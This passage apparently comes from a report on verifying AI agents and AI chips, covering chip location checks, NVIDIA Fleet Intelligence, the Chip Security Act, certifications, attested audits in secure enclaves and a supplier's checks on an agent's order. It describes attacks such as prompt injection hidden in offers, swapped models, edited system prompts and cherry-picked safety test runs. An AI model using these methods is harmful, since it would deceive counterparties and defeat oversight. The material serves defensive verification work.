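| Sworn declaration | The company that has the chips | Lie and risk prosecution |
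| Operator's report | The operator's staff or software | Enter the wrong place |

Inspectors can count the machines and read their serial numbers, so they don't depend on a key. IAPS calls inspections effective but labour-intensive, and says approved outside auditors could help, though no system for approving them exists yet. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to "periodic" inspections because an operator who knows the date can clear out the evidence. Random visits would be harder to prepare for.

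A sworn declaration costs almost nothing, and a false one gives prosecutors grounds to bring charges. It works best on companies that expect to still exist if they are prosecuted. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers often buy through shell companies that disappear once they have shipped the chips.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the methods in September 2026. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, it found that signal delay and physical inspections were the two best. Signal delay was more cost-effective, and CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections.

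The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects a US export-control employee to cost an average of 240,000 dollars a year. The same money would pay for nine landmark servers, each of which could check a chip every hour. A few inspectors are still useful because they can discover that a rack is empty while a computer nearby answers with copied keys.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a free cloud service for monitoring GPUs in data centers. A customer installs a small program on each server to read the hardware's temperature, power use and faults. (NVIDIA calls this program an agent, but it isn't an AI agent.) Once a day or on request, the GPU signs measurements of its state. According to NVIDIA, another of its services then compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

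The GPU's signature doesn't show where the GPU is. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an NVIDIA official said in December 2025 that the software could estimate a location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a simpler method, in which the customer creates "compute zones", such as a data center or a country, and assigns machines to them. The installation command in NVIDIA's *Usage* accepts the zone as optional text. An operator could type "Frankfurt" for a server in Toronto, and the GPU would still pass its integrity check.

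The tool was voluntary until recently. In November 2026 NVIDIA reportedly began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer at that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On November 30, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, NVIDIA went further by requiring some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, which verifies their chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. It said Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

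TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain how it would check locations during audits. NVIDIA may measure delays, or it may compare the customer's labels with what its staff find on site. The method matters because an outsider could recompute a distance from a signed measurement but would have to trust a label.

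If Example Hosting specialises in AI, the requirement may apply to it, but the tool would be of little use for the motor order. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence can attest only GPUs of the Blackwell generation or newer, and only on systems that are not running in confidential-computing mode. The purchasing agent's GPUs meet neither condition, because they are H100s, an older type, and they run in confidential-computing mode because the supplier wants their reports.

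### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make checks on exported AI chips compulsory. Members of both chambers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, which Rehman quotes, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

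The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, which could be periodic site audits, sworn declarations or measurements of signal delay. An earlier draft, a 2025 amendment on the House Rules Committee's website, was stricter about the mechanism, requiring one "that permits location verification". Under the newer wording, a company could comply with an annual visit and a signed form. The deadline has also changed, from 180 days in the original bill to a year.

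As of December 5, 2026, the bill is not law, but it probably soon will be. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in the Business Standard that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve this on December 3. Negotiators expected to release the full text within days. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. Eastland reports that the chip bill changed little in the negotiations and will call for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Inventory monitoring sounds very similar to Fleet Intelligence.

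The bill applies to exports, so it would not cover servers that stay in the United States. A chip that an American company ships to Frankfurt next year would need a mechanism, but a chip already there apparently would not unless somebody transferred it.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it. The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it, according to the news site Infobae.

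In July 2025 the association and other industry groups asked Congress for a full feasibility review before any legislation. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the government conduct a similar review, in which it would assess possible mechanisms, estimate their costs and recommend feasible ones.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that proxies can reroute location pings and that operators can switch them off. Rerouting doesn't defeat a check that times a signed reply, because the detour adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away. Switching the check off does hide the chip's location, but a regulator can treat a missing reply as grounds for an inspection. It will then also inspect honest operators whose networks were down.

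AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update would be enough, because chips already have the hardware to communicate. If new chip designs were needed, a deadline of months would be unrealistic, since they take two or three years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that deployment could take as little as six months. The H100 prototype is evidence that the method is possible, but it doesn't show that it works on hundreds of thousands of chips behind company firewalls.

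Some data centers keep their machines off the internet for security, so landmarks can't reach the chips to time their replies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that such sites could choose audits instead.

Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports its location. China's internet regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as back doors, which NVIDIA denies. Supporters of location checks reply that the checks don't need a remote off switch and that the data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may not reassure customers who distrust American companies as much as they distrust the American government.

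Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore may be serving an American firm or training a model for a Chinese one, because customers can rent chips from anywhere. This limits location checks as a tool of export control, but it matters less to the motor supplier, who wants to know where its prices are stored and already has a receipt linking the order to a chip.

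### What the supplier would need

None of these systems reports to an agent's counterparty. Fleet Intelligence sends its results to NVIDIA and the data center's operator, and the Chip Security Act serves the Commerce Department. An operator can download its Fleet Intelligence inventory as a CSV file, a plain table that anyone can edit. If the deployer forwarded that file, the supplier would have to trust that nobody had altered it.

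A usable statement would need a signature from whoever ran the landmarks:

*location statement = Sign(checker's key, chip numbers ‖ landmark positions ‖ round-trip times ‖ date)*

If the proof of location listed the landmarks' positions and response times, the supplier could draw the circles showing how far the chip could be from each landmark, instead of trusting a conclusion such as "Germany". The chip numbers would have to match those in the GPU reports behind the order. Otherwise, the deployer could have a decoy GPU in Frankfurt answer the landmarks. The proof should also have a recent date, since someone may have moved the server after an older test.

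NVIDIA is the obvious candidate to sign the statements, since it certifies its GPUs' keys and runs servers that the GPUs already contact. It would have to publish a key for them and state the GPU numbers in a form that suppliers can compare. An independent company could also do the timing. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) proposes a similar arrangement for the web, in which a network of independent computers measures a web server's location while a user is connecting to it.

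The supplier could run the check itself by renting three small servers for an hour. It would need the deployer's cooperation, because outsiders can't send messages directly to a GPU in a data center. The deployer's software could pass the nonce to the GPU and return the signed reply. A dishonest deployer could delay the reply, but that would only make the GPU seem farther from the servers and weaken the deployer's claim about its location. The GPU would also need firmware that replies quickly enough to give a useful limit on its distance.

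Exact positions and chip numbers reveal more than the supplier needs. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a machine use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is inside a permitted zone without giving its coordinates. A newer draft has replaced this one. For the motor order, proof that the machine is inside the European Union might be enough.

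Such a statement would complement Example Hosting's custody signature but could not replace it, because a server in a Frankfurt cellar would answer the landmarks as quickly as one in a guarded data center.

For now the deployer has no location statement to attach, and the agent's record is clearer if it admits this than if it leaves the line out:

```
"session": {
  "location_check": "none"
}
```

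The supplier can then see that "Frankfurt" rests on Example Hosting's signature alone.

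## Attaching certifications

The certification line in the purchasing agent's record, "ISO/IEC 42001, Example Agents Ltd", is still only the deployer's claim. It also appears in the block that describes the agent version, between the weights digest and the expiry date, so a hurried reader could think the certification applies to the agent rather than the company.

### What the assessor looked at

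An ISO/IEC 42001 assessment covers matters such as who is responsible for each AI system and how the company assesses risks and corrects faults. The assessor reads policies and records and interviews staff, but may never send the purchasing agent a message. The company keeps its certificate even if the agent's model changes the next day.

Data centers usually point to ISO/IEC 27001, the corresponding standard for information security, and to SOC 2. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, such as limits on who can enter the server room. It isn't strictly a certification. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months. Companies normally show the full report only to customers who promise confidentiality, so the supplier may see a SOC 2 logo but not the failures the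 auditor found.

Test results apply to a model's weights and any instructions the tester gave the model. AIUC-1, a standard from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is meant for agents as companies deploy them, including their tools and safeguards. It comes closest to what the motor supplier wants to know.

| Certification | What could be true | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
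|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Example Agents Ltd has a process for managing AI risks | Someone tested the purchasing agent |
| ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 | Example Hosting controls who enters its server rooms | The agent's software is secure |
| Model test | Example-70B resisted 97 percent of test injections | The agent resists 97 percent with its own instructions and tools |
| AIUC-1 | Purchasing-agent 3.1 passed in June | Version 3.2 would pass today |

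A certificate can also cover less than its title suggests. ISO management certificates have a scope statement, and if Example Hosting's scope is "colocation services, Munich", the certificate is not evidence about the Frankfurt site. A deployer can mislead the supplier by showing four genuine certification logos, without saying anything false.

Certifying companies works best if the companies control the agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of an auditor who confirms that a cloud company runs only agents that have passed certain safety standards. They warn that audits of companies could achieve little if many users modify and deploy their own agents.

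### An entry that software can check

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has a general format for signed statements about a person, company or thing, called *Verifiable Credentials*. The issuer signs the file, and the holder keeps it and shows it to others. A certification needs seven parts, which fit into the format like this:

| Part | Field | What can go wrong without it |
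|---|---|---|
| Issuer | issuer | The deployer could be certifying itself |
| Exact subject | credentialSubject | A finding about version 3.1 could travel with version 3.2 |
| Standard and version | Extra fields in credentialSubject | The supplier can't look up what the agent had to pass |
| Evidence | evidence | Nobody can see what the assessor did |
| Expiry | validUntil | An old finding lasts for ever |
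| Revocation address | credentialStatus | The assessor can't withdraw a mistake |
| Signature | proof | Anyone can change "failed" to "passed" |

A credential can be valid under the format without evidence, an expiry date or a revocation address, so the supplier's software has to require them.

Suppose that a firm called Example Assessors has tested the purchasing agent. The deployer relabels the old line and adds the new credential:

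```
"agent_version": {
  "company_certification": "ISO/IEC 42001, Example Agents Ltd",
  "tools_digest": "sha256:...",
  "agent_certification": {
    "@context": ["..."],
    "type": ["VerifiableCredential"],
    "issuer": "did:web:assessor.example",
    "validFrom": "2026-11-02T00:00:00Z",
    "validUntil": "2027-02-01T00:00:00Z",
    "credentialSubject": {
      "agent": "purchasing-agent 3.2",
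      "weights_digest": "sha256:...",
      "instructions": "sha256:...",
      "tools_digest": "sha256:...",
      "standard": "AIUC-1",
      "standard_version": "...",
      "result": "passed"
    },
    "evidence": [{
      "type": ["TestReport"],
      "report_digest": "sha256:..."
    }],
    "credentialStatus": {
      "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
      "statusPurpose": "revocation",
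      "statusListIndex": "20417",
      "statusListCredential": "..."
    },
    "proof": {
      "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
      "cryptosuite": "eddsa-jcs-2022",
      "verificationMethod": "did:web:assessor.example#key-1",
      "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
      "proofValue": "..."
    }
  }
}
```

The supplier's software gets the public key from assessor.example, the domain named in the issuer line. The supplier still has to decide whether to trust the firm behind that domain.

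The certification's subject is mostly digests, which the supplier can compare with the rest of the record. The assessor has read the agent's secret instructions and signed the same salted digest that appears in the record's "withheld" block. The supplier can therefore see, without reading the instructions, that the assessor tested the ones the record refers to. The price ceiling has its own digest and isn't part of the subject, so that the certification doesn't lapse whenever the manufacturer changes its budget.

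The revocation address leads to a long string of bits, one for each credential the assessor has issued. Bit 20,417 belongs to this credential, and it changes from 0 to 1 if the assessor withdraws the finding. The supplier downloads the whole list, so the assessor doesn't learn which agent the supplier is dealing with. (The standard sets a minimum of 131,072 bits, so that even an assessor with three clients has a list long enough to hide in.)

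### Tests that run inside a TEE

The credential shows that an assessor signed a result, but not that the assessor ran the test. Even an honest assessor may be unable to run it, because a developer with secret weights doesn't want to hand them over. The assessor doesn't want to give the developer the questions either, since the developer could train the model on them. A TEE can receive the weights and the questions, run the test and sign the result together with the model's digest.

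The idea goes back to Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*. They started from model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training and test scores and which readers have to take on trust. In their system, a small program called a measurer runs the test inside an Intel SGX enclave, and the hardware signs the outcome:

*accuracy statement = Sign(H(model) ‖ H(test data) ‖ accuracy)*

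The attestation also contains the measurer's measurement, so that nobody can substitute a measurer that gives higher scores. The digest of the test data stops a developer from reporting a score on easier questions. Someone still has to confirm that the test data is a fair test, and Duddu and colleagues leave that to certificates from outside bodies.

Duddu and colleagues tried the system on six small classifiers, with 12,290 to 14.7 million weights, which sorted census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35 percent to the time an accuracy test took. Attesting a single prediction added about 30 milliseconds to the 0.75 milliseconds the smallest model needed to make it. Signing with a key that the hardware had attested once, as with the receipt key, reduced the extra time to 0.88 milliseconds. The researchers point out that an attestation guarantees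 that a computation took place, but not that it was correct. A measurer with a bug would produce a wrong score with a valid signature.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, deal with a developer and an assessor who don't trust each other. Their design works like this:

1. A TEE starts up, creates a key pair and attests to the public key.
2. The developer and the assessor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights for the TEE, and the assessor encrypts the test program and the questions.
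3. The TEE runs the test program in a sandbox, an isolated area from which it can't tamper with the rest of the software. The program puts out a single overall result, which limits what it could leak about the weights.
4. The TEE signs the result with the digests of the weights, the program and the questions. The signed statement goes into a public transparency log.
5. When the model later serves users, its TEE fetches that statement from the log and refuses any weights with a different digest. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

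Once the last step is in place, the motor supplier could check that the order came from weights with a particular test score. The method would also reveal honest mistakes, such as a deployer loading the wrong version.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic content. The enclave had no GPU, and it was very slow:

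| | Enclave | Same model, ordinary processor | Uncompressed model, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor; the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. But $5.80 is much less than an assessor's daily rate. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU that supports confidential computing to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

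The design has a weak point for the supplier because it lets a developer compress the model inside a TEE, have the compressed copy audited, and deploy the full model with a signed statement that links the two. The researchers treat the copy's audit as a valid approximation. In their own table, however, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower in general knowledge, which is some reason for caution, although it also had a shorter context window. A supplier should accept the audit result only for a model whose digest matches that of the model the assessor tested.

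Tests on GPUs arrived with Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, some of whom had also worked on Laminator. They used an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and the signed result includes the GPU's own attestation. The system can also attest to how a model came about, for example that a compressed copy came from a certain original. They trained the small model GPT-2 and ran tests with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. The times for Llama were:

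| Task | Without signed result | With signed result |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test, questions in protected memory | 7.7 min | 7.9 min |
| The same test, questions on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
| Fine-tuning, data in protected memory | 268.3 min | 268.8 min |
| Compressing the model | 12.9 min | 13.5 min |
| One answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| A session of 50 questions | 227 s | 256 s |

Both columns were measured on a machine with TDX switched on, so the figures don't show the overhead of TDX itself. The extra time is about 29 seconds whether the server produces one answer or fifty, because nearly all of it is spent hashing the 15 gigabytes of weights once. A server that hashes its weights at start-up would not need to repeat this for each order.

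The rows for data in memory and data on disk differ because of a problem with large datasets. Training data may not fit into protected memory, so the program fetches records in random order from an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap them after hashing. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the results:

*dataset digest = h(record₁) × h(record₂) × … mod q*

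Multiplication gives the same result in any order. If three records have the values 5, 7 and 11, their product is 385, and dividing it by a q of 101 leaves a remainder of 82. If someone replaces the third record with one whose value is 12, the remainder is 16. Each value also depends on the record's position number, so the owner can't answer a request for record 3 with record 7. The real q has 2,048 bits, and the method takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. That hardly matters in fine-tuning, where Llama needs 311 milliseconds to process a record, but it is noticeable in a quick multiple-choice test.

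A signed score can still mislead if the developer chooses which score to show. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of passing a borderline safety test. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 88 percent, and the developer may keep every failure private. The machine's owner carries the TEE's network traffic and could block a failing result before it reaches the log. An assessor who supplies the questions can prevent this by allowing only one run or by stating the number of runs in the credential.

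All three systems test models, not agents. The same arrangement could test the purchasing agent if the assessor's program simulated the supplier. The program could, for instance, send 500 invented offers, some with hidden instructions, and count the bad orders. If the agent handled all 500 correctly, the assessor could be 95 percent confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.6 percent of similar offers. Attackers don't choose their offers at random, though, so the failure rate against a determined attacker could be much higher.

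### Certificates that lapse when the tools change

The purchasing agent's credential runs until February, but the deployer could give the agent a web browser tomorrow. The agent would then differ from the one that was tested, and the assessor wouldn't know to revoke the credential unless someone reported the change.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation and proposes certificates that stop working by themselves. The certificate names the agent's model and contains a digest of its tools:

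*tools digest = H(name, version, code digest and permissions of every tool)*

The software puts the tools into a fixed order so that the same set always gives the same digest. Before the agent gets access to anything, a checker computes the digest of its current tools and compares it with the one in the certificate. If the deployer has added, removed or updated a tool, the digests differ and the checker refuses access. The digest leaves out conversations, memories and user preferences because they change all the time and would keep invalidating the certificate. The check therefore doesn't detect a false stock figure that someone has planted in the agent's memory.

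On a laptop, checking a certificate took 97 microseconds and computing the digest of ten tools took 5 microseconds. In a trial with five cooperating agents that called real Claude models, all of Zhou's checks and logs added 10 milliseconds to a job of about 60 seconds. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. In one attack, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and comparing the names exposed the mismatch. Another agent kept the right model name but returned text chosen by the attacker, which only a replay of the declared model revealed.

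An agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Each operation takes under 100 microseconds, so a year's worth takes about a twentieth of a second of computing at most, and Zhou calls this negligible. But the proposal also requires a person or organisation to authorise every change. If each authorisation took ten minutes, the total would be 87 hours a year, and an assessor who repeated the safety tests would need far longer. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically or accept a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool. Both save work by allowing some changes that nobody has examined.

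If an outside service keeps its code secret, its digest covers only the service's name, version and public interface, so the operator can change the code without changing the digest. Closed models have the same problem. And if an agent can run any code it writes, the certificate can list that ability accurately, but the supplier still learns little about what the agent will do.

Zhou's certificate records what an agent may use. It isn't a safety finding, because a manager can authorise an untested tool. But the deployer and the assessor can borrow the mechanism, which is why the purchasing agent's credential has a "tools_digest" line. The attested program computes the digest of the tools it has loaded and adds it to the report:

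*report data = H(receipt key ‖ H(GPU reports) ‖ weights digest ‖ tools digest ‖ nonce)*

If the deployer adds a browser, the next report no longer matches the credential, and the supplier can see that the certification has lapsed even if the assessor doesn't know about the change.

### Which claims an assessor could certify

Chan and colleagues give four examples of claims that an agent's certificate might contain, including which tools the agent can access and how capable it is after any changes since its original training. They reason that weak agents may be easier for strong ones to hijack, so a user might want an agent to deal only with others that are no stronger. If the supplier's ordering system were a modest AI agent, the supplier might prefer a purchasing agent that an assessor had found to be mediocre. To certify an agent's capabilities, an assessor would probably have to study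 the agent's logs, which would reduce the user's privacy.

The third example is how much the agent may do without a human. The assessor could confirm that a person at the manufacturer approves every order above 20,000 euros. Chan and colleagues caution that more oversight doesn't always make an agent more trustworthy. For example, a buyer who approves 80 orders in a morning is unlikely to notice a wrong quantity.

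The fourth concerns sensitive information, such as whether the agent deletes the supplier's prices from its memory after a negotiation. Deletion is hard to observe from outside. An attested program that starts every session with empty memory and has no permanent storage, as in the design from Schnabl and colleagues, would be better evidence than a promise to delete. But the purchasing agent has to remember what it ordered, so it can't erase everything between sessions.

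Certificates could also help after something has gone wrong. If the manufacturer wants to cancel the order and says that someone hijacked its agent, an auditor could read the log and certify that there was a prompt injection. The two companies would have to agree beforehand on an auditor and on what follows from the finding.

Chan and colleagues want certificates to contain only what people can feasibly know about an agent. Passing a test can't show that an agent will never break a rule, so certifying that it won't could create a false sense of security. Claims about future behaviour also become less reliable the longer an agent operates. Sometimes a counterparty can check an agent's work instead of relying on a certificate, for example when a customer tests software the agent wrote.

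### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The company claimed to verify the sites' privacy policies but often made no checks, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. The economist Benjamin Edelman, whom they also cite, found in 2009 that websites with the seal in his data were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

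Certified deployers can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones if certification appeals most to those who most need to reassure customers. Suppose that 950 honest deployers and 50 dishonest ones can buy a certification that involves no real check. The honest ones already have references and loyal customers, so only 10 percent of them (95) buy it, compared with 40 percent of the dishonest ones (20). About 17 percent of certified deployers are then dishonest, compared with 3 percent of the rest. If the assessor turned away 18 of the 20 dishonest applicants, only about 2 percent of certified deployers would be dishonest.

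TRUSTe's seal would have been no more reliable as a Verifiable Credential. The format protects a certifier's finding from forgery, but the signature can be valid even if the certifier did little checking.

Chan and colleagues suggest two remedies: oversight of the certifiers and rules that make them disclose how they work. The ISO standards already have some oversight, since national accreditation bodies examine many of the firms that issue the certificates. The supplier could ask whether Example Assessors has had a similar examination.

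Disclosure could include how many applicants an assessor has refused. If an assessor has passed 400 agents and failed none, either its applicants were unusually good or its checks were lax. Running the test inside a TEE helps catch assessors that skip assessments, as TRUSTe did, but not those whose tests are too easy. An assessor that skipped the test would have no attestation to put in the evidence field.

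The deployer chooses and pays the assessor and can switch to a more lenient one next year, so the assessor has a reason not to be strict. An insurer that covers the supplier against unpaid orders has more reason to be strict, because it would lose money by trusting bad agents. For an order of 40,000 euros, the supplier might reasonably accept findings only from assessors on its insurer's list.

### The auditors due at six AI companies

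On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 "to monitor model safety", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitment is part of an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

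Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a test method. Findings about different companies may therefore not be comparable. The companies have until January 31 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

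These audits would be closest to ISO/IEC 42001, because they examine how a company runs its controls. From them, the motor supplier could learn whether a developer notices when its models break into other people's systems, but not whether a deployer elsewhere has given one of those models sensible instructions or whether a data center in Frankfurt is physically secure. They would be of no use for Example-70B, whose developer isn't one of the six. Each company hires its own auditor, so the question of who pays arises here too.

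If a model's weights are secret, only the developer can currently say which digest belongs to which release. An auditor with access to the developer's machines could compute the digest there, run or watch the safety tests on the same files, and sign a credential listing the digest, the tests and the results. A supplier could then match the credential to an attested order from a closed model without relying on the developer alone. The commitments that Reuters lists don't include this, so a developer would have to agree to it separately.

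## Checking a disclosure before dealing with an agent

The motor order arrives with signatures from the deployer, the server program, the processor, two GPUs, Example Hosting and Example Assessors. The supplier has to check them in a sensible sequence, because some results depend on others. A matching weights digest, for example, means nothing if it comes from a forged report.

### Nine checks

1. Send nonces. The supplier sends one with its offer and expects it back in the receipt. Just before accepting the order, it sends another for the processor's report.
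2. Verify the signatures and certificate chains. The processor's report has to lead back to AMD's root key, the GPU reports to NVIDIA's, and the record as a whole to the deployer's certificate. The software also confirms that the report contains the new nonce and that debugging is off.
3. Compare the measurement with the reference value. The supplier gets this value from the publisher's transparency log and never from the record, since a deployer that changed the program could also change a value printed beside it.
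4. Match the order. The software computes the digest of the order it received and verifies the receipt with the receipt key. It then recomputes the report data from that key, the GPU reports, the weights and tools digests and the nonce. If the result equals the field the processor signed, the key belongs to the measured program.
5. Check the model. The digest of the loaded weights should match the published files of Example-70B.
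6. Check custody. All three chip numbers should appear in Example Hosting's statement, which is valid until December 31.
7. Check the location. The entry is "none", so the supplier has only Example Hosting's word for Frankfurt.
8. Check the certifications. The agent's credential has to list the same weights, instructions and tools as the record. It must not have expired, and bit 20,417 in the assessor's revocation list has to be 0. The ISO/IEC 42001 entry is a line of text without the certifier's signature, so it counts for nothing until someone looks it up.
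9. Apply the policy. The supplier has decided in advance what it requires for an order of this size.

The cryptographic checks come before anything that needs a person, so a crude forgery costs the supplier milliseconds and not a phone call.

The purchasing agent's record passes, apart from the missing location evidence, but working through it exposes a gap. The credential and the record contain the same digest of the agent's instructions, yet the processor's report doesn't cover that digest. The supplier has only the deployer's word that the agent is using the instructions the assessor read. The deployer can fix this by having the attested program compute the digest when it loads them:

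*report data = H(receipt key ‖ H(GPU reports) ‖ weights digest ‖ tools digest ‖ instructions digest ‖ nonce)*

The checks take very little time once the supplier has done the preparation. The estimates below are based on assumed times of 5 milliseconds per hardware report, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, and half a millisecond for the receipt, as in Guan's prototype.

| Check | Data | Supplier's time |
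|---|---|---|
| Nonces | 32 bytes | Negligible |
| Signatures and chains | Three reports and their certificates, about 20 KB | 15 ms |
| Measurement | 48 bytes | Negligible |
| Order and receipt | A few KB | 0.5 ms |
| Weights digest | 32 bytes | Negligible, after one download of 140 GB |
| Custody | Under 1 KB | Negligible, after half an hour of reading and phoning |
| Location | None | None |
| Certification | Credential of about 2 KB, revocation list of 16 KB | 0.1 s, mostly for the download |
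| Policy | None | Negligible |

Downloading the weights takes about three hours at 100 megabits per second. The supplier needs to do this only once per model release, and can skip it if it trusts the digest that the developer publishes. The agent's server has to finish the GPU reports before the processor's report, because the processor's report contains their digest. If each of the three reports takes a tenth of a second, together they would take about 0.3 seconds.

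### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment

The supplier's ordering system may be an AI agent, and its developers could be tempted to show the model the record and ask whether it looks all right. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) measured how much protection an agent's model gives without separate checks. The study simulated organisations whose agents handled admissions, financial aid and student records, and staged 14 kinds of attack, with up to 75 trials each on five models. Without checks, an attack usually failed only if a model happened to refuse. The researchers then added checks in ordinary code outside the model.

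| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Edited system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Expired identity certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Replayed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |

In the swapped-model trials, the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. The perfect scores are expected, because a program that compares two values will detect a difference. The replay check did worse because it looked for a transaction number that some models left out. The supplier can avoid this by having ordinary software store every nonce and order digest and refuse repeats. None of the checks targeted prompt injection, which arrives as text inside a properly signed request.

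Normal tasks succeeded 92 percent of the time with the checks and 91 percent without them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. But the simulation ran in a single process with no attesting hardware. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the caller's own host reports which model is running, so a dishonest host can report any model. The processor's signature in the motor order makes a false report much harder.

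### When one part is wrong

If the record has a single fault, the supplier's response should depend on how likely an innocent explanation is and how the fault affects the rest of the evidence.

**An old report** still has a valid AMD signature but contains the wrong nonce. A server may just be reusing stored reports to save time, so the supplier asks again with a new nonce. If another old report comes back, the machine may no longer be able to produce a good one, and the supplier should decline the order.

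**A genuine report from another machine** is more suspicious. The deployer could run the agent on an unprotected computer and forward the supplier's nonce to an attested server elsewhere. The report would be genuine and fresh, but the recomputed report data would not match, because the report would cover the attested server's receipt key and a different key would have signed the order. The deployer can't sign the order with the attested server's key, because that key never leaves the server's protected memory.

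This may also be innocent, since the session could have moved to a new server during the negotiation. In that case the deployer can have the new server produce and sign the order again. If the deployer can't, the supplier should refuse the order and keep the evidence. If the order comes from the attested server but that server isn't one of Example Hosting's, the report data will match and the fault will show up only in the custody check, as a missing chip number.

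**An unknown weights digest** matches none of the published files. The right program ran, but it loaded something other than Example-70B, perhaps a quantized copy or a version fine-tuned on old orders. The certification also fails, because the assessor signed the digest of the original weights. The supplier can ask for a signed record linking the copy to the original, but the record would show only where the copy came from. The supplier should still treat the model as untested and phone the manufacturer's buyer to confirm the quantity.

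**An expired certification** would appear if the agent used the same credential to place another order on February 2, 2027. The agent itself may not have changed. The supplier can ask the assessor whether a renewal is under way and accept smaller orders in the meantime. If the assessor has revoked the certification, the supplier should stop accepting orders until it knows why.

**If the custody signature is missing**, the supplier can't rule out that the deployer has physical access to the server and has forged the report on which most of the other checks depend. Most small hosts sign nothing, so the omission isn't a sign of fraud. But the supplier should give the hardware evidence little more weight than the deployer's word, and ask for payment before shipping.

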